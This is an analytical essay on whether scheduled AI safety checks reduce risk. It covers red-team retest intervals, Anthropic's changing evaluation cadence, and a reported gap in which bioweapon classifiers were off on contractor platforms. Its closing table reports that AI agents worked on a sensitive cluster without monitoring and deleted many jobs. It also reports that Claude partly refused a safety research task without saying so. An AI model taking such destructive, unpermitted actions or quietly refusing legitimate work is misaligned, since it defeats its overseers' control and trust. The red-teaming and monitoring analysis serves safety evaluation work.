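# Do scheduled safety procedures in AI development reduce risk?

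## What a scheduled safety procedure is and how it could reduce risk

A scheduled safety procedure is a safety task that people carry out because a set time has passed, whether or not they know of any change in what they are checking. Examples include yearly fire drills, routine medical check-ups and the overhaul of an aircraft engine after a fixed number of flying hours. The practice has spread to artificial intelligence. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adopted a three-month evaluation interval, and New York City requires annual audits of the algorithms that employers use in hiring. Software companies advise their customers to repeat red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, every few months.

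A scheduled safety procedure can catch a fault before it does harm. It can also take up staff time and attention for years after its results have stopped affecting anything. Telling a useful procedure from a useless one requires evidence, but few published studies compare AI systems tested monthly, quarterly or not at all. Better comparisons exist in computer security, aviation, workplace safety and medicine, though applying them to AI requires inference.

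### Scheduled, event-triggered and continuous checks

An event-triggered procedure is a safety task that people carry out because something has happened, such as the arrival of a new model, the connection of a new tool or an incident. It depends on somebody noticing the event and judging it important enough to act on. A continuous check examines the system's behaviour while it is in use, usually by sampling, so it covers only what users happen to do. A scheduled check doesn't depend on somebody noticing an event or on what users do, but it leaves the system unexamined between dates.

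Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, distinguishes continuous evaluation from scheduled evaluation. Continuous evaluation scores a sample of live traffic, while scheduled evaluation runs test datasets at intervals to detect drift, a gradual change in how the system behaves. But Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* uses "continuous" for red-teaming runs that customers schedule at set times. Microsoft (2025), announcing new features, used the same word for event-triggered tests, which start whenever a programmer commits a change to the code. Buyers may therefore need to ask what "continuous" means in a product description.

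Microsoft gives ten evaluations of live traffic per hour as an example rate. At that rate, if the evaluator always recognises the fault, a fault that appears in one interaction in a thousand takes 100 hours on average to catch, a little over four days. One that appears in one interaction in 100,000 takes 10,000 hours, or nearly fourteen months. A fault that only a skilled attacker can bring out may not enter the sample until an attack is under way, whereas red-teamers deliberately look for such faults.

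### Microsoft's retest intervals

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* gives a schedule for testing AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can take actions as well as write text. It advises organisations to retest high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk agents every six months, with extra scans after a significant change such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection. Each retest should include the attack scenarios from the original deployment test and any that the security team has developed since. Microsoft warns against rerunning the same set indefinitely.

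Microsoft says agents need retesting because a model update, new reference data, an added tool or an edited instruction can open a vulnerability that did not exist at the first test. It recommends testing riskier, faster-changing agents more often because they have more chances to go badly wrong. Neither is a reason to choose three months in particular. Microsoft calls its intervals "a reasonable starting cadence" and cites no trial, incident record or calculation to show that quarterly retests catch more than yearly ones, or that monthly retests would be wasteful. It cites only its own product documentation and pricing, and it recommends that customers manage the schedule with Foundry, which it sells.

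The intervals are a vendor's judgement. They may be right, but an organisation that adopts them should treat them as a first guess that it can correct using its own results.

### From a check to a prevented harm

A check prevents harm directly only if a fault arises, the check covers and detects it, someone acts on the finding, and the repair holds. If any of these doesn't happen, the harm is as likely as before.

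AI systems can develop faults even when nobody has decided to change much. Microsoft, promoting its monitoring tools, points to model updates, small edits to prompts, drift in retrieval pipelines (the software that fetches documents for a model to draw on) and users who behave in ways the test set did not cover. A system can also become vulnerable without changing, because an outsider has invented a new attack. This is probably the best argument for testing AI systems on a schedule, since nothing inside the organisation would prompt a retest unless someone on the staff follows the research on attacks.

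Coverage is how much of the system, and of its possible failures, a procedure examines, and it can be narrow. In Microsoft's sample code for a red-team run, three automatic evaluators score the agent for taking prohibited actions, straying from its task and leaking sensitive data. Two of the three attack strategies disguise a request by reversing or encoding its text, and the third hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Conversations last up to five turns. The customer reviews and confirms the list of prohibited actions beforehand. The run does not test for prohibited actions missing from that list, or for attacks that need more than five turns to work. Customers can widen these settings, but scheduled runs repeat whatever settings they chose.

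Detection probability is the chance that one run of a procedure finds a fault that is present. It can be low even where coverage is good, because testers have to bring the behaviour out with prompting, tools and training, which researchers call elicitation. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers can estimate detection probability by planting known faults, called seeded faults, and counting how many a run finds. If it finds six out of twenty, the estimate is 0.3, though this may be too high if planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. Yield, the number of new, real faults that a run finds, is simpler to record but harder to interpret, because zero yield may mean either that the system is sound or that the procedure misses faults.

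Someone then has to act on what a test finds. Weedon (2025), a former head of red-teaming at the games company Niantic, made this point in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, which discusses a contest in which OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize pool for new vulnerabilities in two of its models. Weedon argued that the value of red-teaming depends on how its results influence decisions, and asked OpenAI to disclose whether findings lead to changes or only to documentation. The contest was a single event, but the argument applies more strongly to a test that recurs every quarter. OpenAI also limited how it could respond to findings by releasing the models openly for anyone to use and modify. As Weedon notes, this meant giving up the power to revoke access or add safeguards later. A retest might still find a fault in such a model, but nobody could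 repair every copy.

Last, the repair has to keep working. A regression is the return of a fault that developers had fixed, or the loss of a safeguard that had worked. Developers can look for regressions with a red-team rerun, which repeats earlier red-team tests on the same or an updated system, with old or new attacks. A rerun shows a regression only if an attack that the system once resisted now succeeds. Microsoft counts an agent as having regressed if it passed every scenario at deployment and fails new scenarios after a model update, but the agent might have failed those new scenarios at deployment too. Developers therefore have reason to keep old scenarios in the test set even when they add little coverage, and to try a new scenario on the previous version of the system before attributing a failure to the update.

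The probabilities along this chain multiply. With illustrative values of 0.8 for coverage, 0.6 for detection, 0.7 for action and 0.9 for a lasting repair, one run has about a 0.3 probability of removing a given fault, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

A check can also reduce risk without finding anything. Developers who expect a test may take more care beforehand, especially if failing it would delay a release. A known date weakens this effect somewhat, since people can take care just before the test and relax after it. Regular runs also keep people in practice. Testers stay familiar with the system, and the staff who would handle a real incident learn whom to call. Both effects are plausible, but anyone defending a procedure that never finds a fault can cite them. A manager who relies on them should name the behaviour that the procedure is supposed to change and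 check whether it has changed.

### How long a fault lasts

Exposure time is how long a fault exists before someone finds it. It depends on the interval between runs, T, and the detection probability, d.

Take a lasting fault, one that stays in place until a run finds it, and let it arise at a random moment between two runs. On average half an interval, T/2, passes before the next run. That run finds the fault with probability d. If it misses, a full interval T passes before the next attempt, and the same chance d applies again. The average number of runs up to and including the first success is 1/d, so the average number of misses is 1/d − 1, and each miss costs T. Therefore:

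expected exposure time = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

With quarterly runs (T = 90 days), a fault lasts 55 days on average if the test is good (d = 0.9) and 255 days if it is poor (d = 0.3). Running the poor test every 45 days doubles the number of runs and shortens the average to about 128 days, which is still more than twice the average for the good test run quarterly.

| Interval between runs | d = 0.9 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.3 |
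|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 28 days | 53 days | 128 days |
| 90 days | 55 days | 105 days | 255 days |
| 180 days | 110 days | 210 days | 510 days |

If the detection probability is at most 0.5, doubling it always shortens average exposure more than halving the interval between runs does, by a quarter of the original interval. Halving the interval can still cost less, because an automated run is cheap to repeat, whereas a better test may need skilled people. Some faults also last longer than average. At a detection probability of 0.3, about 24 percent go undetected through four runs in a row, which is a year of testing on a quarterly schedule.

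The same arithmetic shows when an event trigger is worth adding. Suppose that a model upgrade introduces the fault at a random point in the quarter and the organisation tests immediately, then continues on its normal schedule. That first test misses the fault with probability 1 − d, so average exposure falls from 55 days to 5.5 at d = 0.9, and from 255 days to about 179 at d = 0.3. When the test straight after a known change is strong, scheduled tests add little protection against faults from that change, and are mainly useful for finding faults that nobody had a reason to suspect.

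A fault remains until developers repair it, so repair time adds to how long it lasts after a test finds it. Failed repairs matter more than this delay. If a quarterly test has d = 0.9 but developers properly fix only half of the faults it finds, and unfixed faults wait for the next run, the probability that a run leads to a given fault being fixed is 0.45, and the average fault lasts about 155 days.

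All these figures hold only if the runs are independent, meaning that a miss in one run doesn't change the chance of success in the next. Scheduled tests often aren't independent. In the extreme case, every run repeats the same attacks and gives the same results. If those attacks can expose 30 percent of faults, the first run after such a fault arises will find it, which takes 45 days on average under a quarterly schedule. No run will find the other 70 percent. Halving the interval cuts the average delay for detectable faults to about 23 days, but the others still go undetected.

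Real reruns usually fall between the extremes. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that failed in March may succeed in June even if neither the model nor the attack has changed. New attacks and different testers make reruns more independent, so Microsoft's advice to keep adding scenarios has a firmer basis than its choice of intervals. If a procedure doesn't cover a problem at all, d is zero, and running the procedure more often won't help.

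### Procedures that survive as ritual

A procedure has become a ritual when it continues even though its results no longer affect what an organisation builds, releases or repairs. Sociologists have long been able to explain why organisations would keep such procedures.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, started from the gap between an organisation's formal structure (its departments, programmes and official procedures) and what its staff do day to day. They argued that organisations adopt formal structure not only because it is the most effective way to coordinate complex work, as prevailing theories held, but also because laws, professions and public opinion treat it as proper. They called these expectations "myths", meaning rules that people take for granted whatever their effect on results. Conforming brings an organisation legitimacy and resources, and keeps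 it from looking negligent. One of their examples is that companies need safety departments, safety programmes and no-smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the signs.

General rules often fit particular work badly, and close inspection would record the misfit and could damage an organisation's legitimacy. Organisations therefore separate their formal rules from their daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They keep the formal structure on display, let staff settle the real work informally, and inspect only for show. If this argument holds for red-teaming, companies are under pressure to choose tests with a low detection probability, because a series of tests that the system always passes protects a company's reputation better than a series that finds faults.

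Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling, in which formal procedures lose contact with the work, mostly where outsiders cannot easily judge what an organisation produces. Customers and governments can inspect and discredit a car more easily than a high-school graduate. AI safety looks closer to the school than to the car factory, since its product is harm that did not occur. But the article offers only a theory, illustrations and hypotheses for others to test, with no estimate of how often decoupling happens.

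In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Power asked why auditing had grown so rapidly in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He traced the growth to political demands for accountability and control, which can persist whether or not the audits improve anything. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discussed three weaknesses that critics had found in the book: its focus on the United Kingdom, its tendency to pick cases that already showed the effect, and its lack of a mechanism to explain how the effect persists. The second is the most serious for anyone judging a particular audit, because examples of ritual audits show that they exist but not what share of all audits they make up.

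Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish safety work, which is activity whose primary purpose is to manage safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. Safety work may contribute to the safety of work, but they argue that it is primarily a performance, and that organisations present evidence of the activity instead of the outcome because the outcome is extremely difficult to measure. For example, a log showing that an AI company ran all four quarterly red-team tests is evidence that the tests took place, but not that they reduced risk.

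Some fieldwork supports them. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrate on administration, on demonstrating safety to others and on affirming that the organisation values it. They found it hard to make physical changes to the work, and often could not state an objective for their tasks. The study covers one occupation outside AI and did not measure injuries, so it is stronger evidence about what safety staff do than about any resulting harm.

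Regulators face the same difficulty. At a session that Comcare, an Australian workplace safety regulator, held with Provan and Rae, the organisers asked inspectors what evidence they rely on when they regulate management systems hoping to influence frontline work. The same question applies to a law that requires an annual AI audit. Vendors already sell AI testing partly as a way to demonstrate compliance. Microsoft (2025), for example, advertised a tool that lets non-technical staff run quick red-team tests "for compliance and governance". Developers also use the tool to find faults in prototypes, so its use for compliance does not prove that the testing is merely a ritual.

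A ritual may still provide legitimacy and reassurance, which have value to a company and its customers. Rae and Provan argue that an organisation that did no safety work could not convince stakeholders it was doing enough, and so could not pursue its core business. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well or badly. They thought displays of confidence can commit staff to making things work behind the scenes, and denied that such confidence is fraudulent. But reassurance becomes a hazard when people drop other precautions because of a test that could not have found the fault.

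A procedure can please outsiders without being a ritual. The same quarterly test can satisfy a customer and stop a bad release. A year of clean results doesn't show whether the test reduces risk, which depends on whether a bad result would have changed anything. Because outsiders value these procedures, it is awkward for any single manager to retire one, meaning to end it deliberately, with a reason and a plan for noticing if that was a mistake. The construction industry has treated this as a shared problem. According to RMIT's *New Findings from SHINe*, research there is the basis for an industry-led effort to rid health and safety management systems of "safety clutter", meaning safety work that does not make operations safer.

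## Anthropic's three-month evaluation interval

Anthropic promised in 2023 to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, missed the date once by three days, and doubled the interval to six months in 2024. It argued that testing less often would allow better tests. The exposure-time formula can at least be used to calculate how much better the tests would have to be to make up for the longer interval.

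### The 2023 rule

Anthropic (2023) set the interval in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment about the risk of a model directly causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 was for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a risk of catastrophe, and it included Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by making a biological weapon easier to build, or would show early signs that it could replicate itself without human help. Anthropic committed to strengthen its security before training such a model, so it needed to know how close each model was to level 3.

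Anthropic planned to use dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do specific dangerous things. It would run them every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even if that came in the middle of training.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute adjusts that amount for better methods. If a new technique uses the same amount of calculation to produce a model as good as one that would have needed four times as much under the old methods, effective compute has risen fourfold. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through the model's performance, for example by measuring how well the model predicts text it has not seen.

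Anthropic argued for the fourfold figure by pointing to a safety margin. It aimed for its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. Because that margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that narrowly passed one round could grow until the next without reaching that level, and training could continue while staff ran the tests.

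The three-month rule covered improvements that a model can gain without a new training run. Developers can fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller, more specific set of data), connect it to tools such as a web browser, or learn to write better prompts. These improvements often come in small steps, none of which seems worth a full retest, and outsiders discover some of them. A scheduled evaluation measures their combined effect even if nobody has tracked them. But Anthropic gave no calculation to justify three months instead of two or five. It expected to tighten its testing as risks grew, and suggested that higher safety levels might require an evaluation at every doubling of effective compute.

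### The first year under the rule

Some evaluations fit into three months more easily than others. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) described the methods its teams were using. Question-and-answer sets were quick to run but could be a poor guide to real-world risk. Trials comparing people who had access to the model with people who had only a search engine were more informative about misuse, but they took a long time and needed enough participants for sound statistics. Tests of autonomous action required engineers to build realistic virtual environments and staff to review what the model did with its tools. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not guarantee that testers were bringing out everything a model could do.

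In October 2024 the company reviewed how well it had kept to the policy. The review, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes on its page of policy updates, lists four shortfalls:

- Staff finished the most recent set of evaluations three days after the three-month date.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. The review names chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers ask the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which they collect several answers and keep the best.
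- Staff replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with others, without the policy update that the rules arguably required.
- In one domain, nobody had designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold safety margin.

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. Staff had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, and the results still showed that the models were far enough from the thresholds. The company was assessing its own work, though it also disclosed the shortfalls itself.

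The late tests are the best known of the four and probably the least important. A delay of three days adds at most three days to the exposure time of any fault, while weak elicitation can add far more. If leaving out a standard technique lowers the detection probability of a quarterly test from 0.6 to 0.5, average exposure rises by 30 days, from 105 to 135, which is ten times the effect of the delay. Weak tests are also harder to notice than late ones, because finding them takes a second team with the skill to run the test better. A rule that sets only the test date therefore directs attention to delays, even though weak elicitation is the larger problem.

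### The move to six months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024) required a comprehensive assessment whenever a model became "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one. A model met that description if its effective compute had risen fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. The six-month clause was therefore a scheduled procedure in practice, although it was worded like an event trigger.

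Besides changing the interval, Version 2.0 allowed about a month to finish testing and reach a decision after a model met the standard. That month adds to exposure time unless the old quarterly rounds took just as long. A model that stayed below the standard required no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order an assessment at any time.

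Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Similarly, according to the review, the longer interval would avoid rushed elicitation. This explanation is plausible because human trials and virtual environments take a long time to prepare, but the three-day delay is weak evidence for it. If three more days could noticeably improve the evaluations, a grace period of a week or two might have solved the problem without adding three months to the interval. The missing elicitation techniques are better evidence because they suggest that teams were short of time or methods throughout the round.

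### How much better the tests would have to be

The fault in this case is a dangerous ability that a model has gained without its developer noticing. In the exposure-time formula, T(1/d − 1/2), let T be the old quarterly interval, d the detection probability of a quarterly round and d′ that of a half-yearly one. Exposure is no worse after the change if

2T(1/d′ − 1/2) ≤ T(1/d − 1/2), which gives d′ ≥ 4d/(2 + d)

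| Detection probability, quarterly | Average exposure | Detection probability needed, half-yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 405 days | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 255 days | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 180 days | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 135 days | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 105 days | 0.92 |
| above 0.67 | under 90 days | cannot be reached |

When the interval between tests doubles from 90 to 180 days, a poor test has to become nearly twice as likely to find an ability to keep the average time before detection the same. If the quarterly test already finds two abilities in three, the half-yearly test would have to be perfect, because even a perfect test every 180 days leaves an ability undetected for 90 days on average, as the quarterly test does. If the quarterly test finds more than two in three, no improvement in testing can make up for the longer interval.

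Anthropic published no measurement of either probability. It could have retested a model from one of the rushed rounds after several more months of work on elicitation and reported the difference in scores. It could also have trained a test model to have a known hidden ability and counted how often each kind of round found it. Without such figures, the claim that fewer rounds allowed better testing remains an impression from inside the company, though it may well be accurate, since the people who held it had run the tests.

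Anthropic's account of the first year is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The company said in its announcement that standard techniques might have brought out "slightly better" performance. If the shortfall was slight, correcting it could raise detection only slightly, too little to offset a doubled interval. For the correction to justify the change, the shortfall must have been larger, and the earlier rounds weaker, than Anthropic implied.

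The first of two replies on Anthropic's behalf is that the formula assumes independent rounds, whereas a team that leaves out chain-of-thought prompting in March is likely to leave it out in June and miss the same abilities again. Suppose that every round misses the same things, and that a half-yearly test able to find six out of ten dangerous abilities replaces a quarterly test able to find only three of those six. The developer would learn of three abilities an average of 45 days later, but would also find three that the quarterly test would have missed altogether. Most people would accept that trade. However, it depends on the better test existing, and a longer interval gives the developer time to build one but doesn't guarantee it.

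The other reply is that a longer wait between tests added little risk if models in 2024 were still well short of any dangerous ability, as Anthropic's evaluations indicated.

### The safety margin and the calendar

A footnote in Version 2.0 on the pace of AI progress allows a rough check on the second reply. Anthropic estimated that the compute used in frontier training runs had grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements after the main training run contributed a factor of about 3, which it called an informal estimate.

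The first two factors multiply to about 11.8 a year. At that rate, effective compute rises fourfold in a little under seven months, so the three-month rule would usually have triggered a developer's tests before the compute rule did. The six-month rule would have fallen due at about the same time as the compute rule, so it would have added little.

If improvements after the main training run amount to a threefold gain each year, they come to a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. On their own, both are small beside the sixfold safety margin of 2023, which supports the view that six months was a tolerable wait. But they can also come on top of a rise just short of fourfold since the model's last test. On these assumptions, three months of fine-tuning and tools would bring the total rise to about 5.3 times, which is within the margin, while six months would bring it to about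 6.9 times, so in the worst case the original design worked with a three-month rule but not with a six-month one.

Anthropic removed the sixfold margin in the same revision that lengthened the interval. It said that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large a margin a model needed. Instead, it asked staff for informal forecasts of how much test results would rise before the next round with further training and elicitation. Anthropic was candid about the state of the science, but not knowing the right margin is usually a reason to test sooner. The averages also hide differences between abilities. A single new tool could sharply improve one ability, such as finding flaws in software, while barely changing the others.

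Models have since moved closer to the thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. A six-month wait that was harmless in 2024, when models were well below the thresholds, is harder to defend for a model that may be just under one. Version 2.0 allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training of a model that was barely below a threshold, but it had no provision for shortening the calendar interval.

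Anthropic could also have run quick tests every three months, or every month, and human trials every six months. The 2023 policy already allowed evaluations in stages, so that staff could use a simple multiple-choice test to decide whether a longer one was necessary. Version 2.0 moved partly in this direction by separating preliminary from comprehensive assessments, but it set no fixed dates for the preliminary ones, which were to be done routinely and "as needed". Only the thorough tests needed more time, so Anthropic had less need to choose between frequent and thorough testing than the changelog suggests.

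### Later versions and other developers

Versions 2.1 and 2.2, in March and May 2025, made no recorded change to the interval. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to publish Risk Reports on its models every three to six months but sets no separate interval for evaluations. The reports must give evaluation results for each model they cover, so their schedule indirectly affects when Anthropic tests its models, but staff have no deadline for repeating the tests.

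Anthropic disclosed only part of this change to the public. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, treats the Risk Report schedule as a weaker replacement for the old testing trigger. It finds that the post announcing version 3 gave the new schedule but didn't mention that Anthropic had removed the fourfold compute trigger.

The current policy also requires an analysis between Risk Reports, either when Anthropic publicly deploys a model it has determined to be significantly more capable than those already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both triggers depend on the company first noticing the change. If an ability is hard to bring out, a developer may need a careful evaluation to discover it, but under these rules that evaluation may not happen until the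 ability has been discovered. Evaluating on a fixed date avoids this problem, though some rounds will be wasted, and it works only if the test is good enough to find what routine use has missed.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give some support to fixed dates in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, arguing that AI abilities can improve rapidly and unpredictably, possibly before adequate safeguards exist. They scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. One criterion was how often a company commits to evaluate its models. Anthropic scored 100 percent, for a policy that predates version 3, because it was the only company to set both a fixed time interval and a compute interval. The South Korean company Naver scored 90 percent for testing every three months or whenever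 performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10 percent or less because they did not commit to regular intervals.

These scores provide little evidence about which interval is safer. A six-month rule outscored a three-month one, and Stelling and colleagues state that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. They also warn that a company's practice may differ from its published framework. The scores do show how unusual Anthropic's rule was, even after the company relaxed it. Microsoft was one of the few other companies to set an interval. It committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months to keep up with fine-tuning and tools, the same reason Anthropic gave for its calendar rule.

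Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI had a rule that combined time and compute as Anthropic's did. Google DeepMind's framework tied safeguard updates to the results of monitoring after release, with no commitment to stress-test the safeguards periodically. OpenAI promised to publish evaluation results for "major deployments", a commitment that depended on events rather than a schedule. Anthropic had the firmest schedule, but OpenAI scored highest of the twelve for describing how it would elicit a model's full abilities, at 90 percent against Anthropic's 75 percent. The comparison does not show which of the two would find a dangerous ability sooner.

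Developers may have a growing reason to avoid exact dates. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI, provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised tests every three months has clearly missed its commitment if it finishes three days late, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to test "as needed," even if it tests less often and less well.

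## Anthropic's periodic risk reports and the safeguard gap they missed

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its fixed interval for evaluations and began publishing risk assessments on a schedule. The first, published that month, gave a rating of very low to the risk that Anthropic's models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. But the filters meant to prevent this had not been running for about 50,000 outside contractors since May 2025. The second report, in August, disclosed the gap and raised the February rating from very low to low. Whether this counts for or against scheduled reporting depends largely on how Anthropic found the gap, which published accounts do not make clear.

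### What a Risk Report has to contain

In a Risk Report, Anthropic describes its models and their safeguards together and judges the overall danger. The system card it publishes with each new model deals mainly with that model. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models and practices as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication.

In each report, Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed, even temporarily, from the previous report's description. It must reconsider decisions to use powerful new models internally between reports, and list the goals it missed from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public targets. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, points out that these targets are not binding.

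Company experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Outsiders may then review its evidence and reasoning. Anthropic has to commission an external review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times.

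About once a year, a third party also reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer would therefore fault Anthropic for a late report, but not for a punctual one that overlooked a broken safeguard.

Between scheduled reports, the policy requires additional analyses when certain events occur, such as the public release of a markedly more capable model. People can disagree about whether such an event has happened. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an online critique, argues that the company broke its version 3 rules over Mythos, a powerful model that it released first to selected partners. Anthropic had not defined "public release". The critique argues that if giving the model to 40 additional organisations counted as a public release, the earlier release to the launch partners did too.

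### Eleven months without the filters

The filters are blocking classifiers, programs that screen conversations with a model and stop it from helping to build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a news account of the August report, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. On these platforms, contractors talk to models and judge their answers to help Anthropic improve the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges during that period.

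Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these contractors. Many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even what Anthropic calls CB-1 threat actors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses CB-1 to mean meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. Anthropic conceded in a footnote to the August report that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

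The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic. Staff who reviewed the logs would have seen nothing from these platforms even if contractors had asked for weapon designs every day, so the lack of alerts was not evidence that contractors were using the models safely.

### The search through old conversations

After finding the gap, Anthropic searched the stored conversations for misuse. It had its Claude Sonnet 5 model read every message that a person had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to make the models misbehave, which left 62 from other sources.

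Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations touched on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

The search was less thorough where misuse could have been disguised than where it would have been conspicuous. A malicious person hired as a red-teamer would have had a good excuse for asking about weapons, but staff read only 30 of about 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Even if all 30 were harmless, a sample of that size can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that about 35 of the 378 were harmful. A few people could have read the rest in a few days.

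How likely the model itself is to detect requests for forbidden material also matters. Anthropic could have estimated this from the red-teaming exercises by counting how many of the contractors' conversations Sonnet 5 flagged, since many of those contractors had been asking for such material on purpose. The Next Web does not report such a count.

Anthropic's conclusion also rested on most of the conversations being short. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading of the report, Anthropic reasoned that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. The commentator thezvi (2026) disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that someone may be held up by only one or two specific problems, which a single conversation could solve. If only long collaborations are dangerous, Anthropic could focus its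 search on contractors with many related conversations, but if one good answer is enough, it has to catch single exchanges among 133 million.

### Why the February report missed the gap

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed the protections around its more capable models. They included classifiers, which the company tested through red-teaming and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws), and manual vetting of users it exempted from the classifiers. But about 50,000 contractors were in practice exempt, and Anthropic had vetted none of them.

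Anthropic later explained that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so publishing the same report every month would not have revealed this fault.

The tests that Anthropic cited looked mainly for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a working classifier. Contractors on the feedback platforms didn't need a jailbreak because no classifier was running there. thezvi remarks that if someone claimed to have got around Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had used a route the classifiers didn't cover. A company can spend heavily on making a classifier harder to defeat without knowing where it is running.

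Anthropic published its first Risk Report about nine months after the gap opened. No earlier report could have caught it, so the reporting schedule does not explain most of the delay. If a report in February had caught the gap, Anthropic could have closed it perhaps two months sooner. About 24 million of the 133 million exchanges would then not have been affected, assuming steady traffic.

A much simpler check would have worked better. Each day, an automated program could send a harmless test message that the classifiers ought to block through every platform, and alert staff if an answer came back. This is a simple form of seeded fault. If each test had a 0.9 probability of detecting a gap, daily testing would find one in under a day on average, compared with 90 days for a flawless review every six months. Staff would still need a complete list of the routes to the models. They could compile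 it from computing or billing records, since a list written from memory would probably omit the same platforms as the report.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which criticized the first report, had already proposed a similar addition to future reports, a section called "Risks Not Considered" that would give a reason for each omission. The proposal concerned kinds of risk, but it could apply equally to platforms. The section would have helped only if someone had remembered the feedback platforms and asked whether to include them.

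### How the failures came to light

The best evidence that Risk Reports reduce risk would be that drafting one had led staff to find the flag. The Next Web, ai.rud.is and thezvi all discuss the gap, but none explains how Anthropic discovered it.

Work on a scheduled report probably didn't reveal the missing classifiers, because they were running again by April, about two months after the first report, and the second wasn't due until late May at the earliest. Staff might have started on the second report early, though, or the flag might have disappeared for some other reason and been noticed only later. An outside tip about the same platforms also reached Anthropic in April and led it to confirm that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key (a password that gives software access to a model) and had used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Investigating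 that incident could easily have exposed the missing classifiers, but no account connects the two.

For several other failures in the August report, commentators do describe the discovery.

| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Contractors used an API key that they should not have had | An outsider tipped off Anthropic |
| AI agents worked on a sensitive computing cluster without monitoring or permission checks | One of them deleted a large number of jobs |
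| Training data included transcripts that Anthropic had meant to exclude | Staff were investigating worrying behaviour in a recent model |
| Claude partly refused a safety research task without making this clear | Staff reviewed the notebooks by hand three days later |

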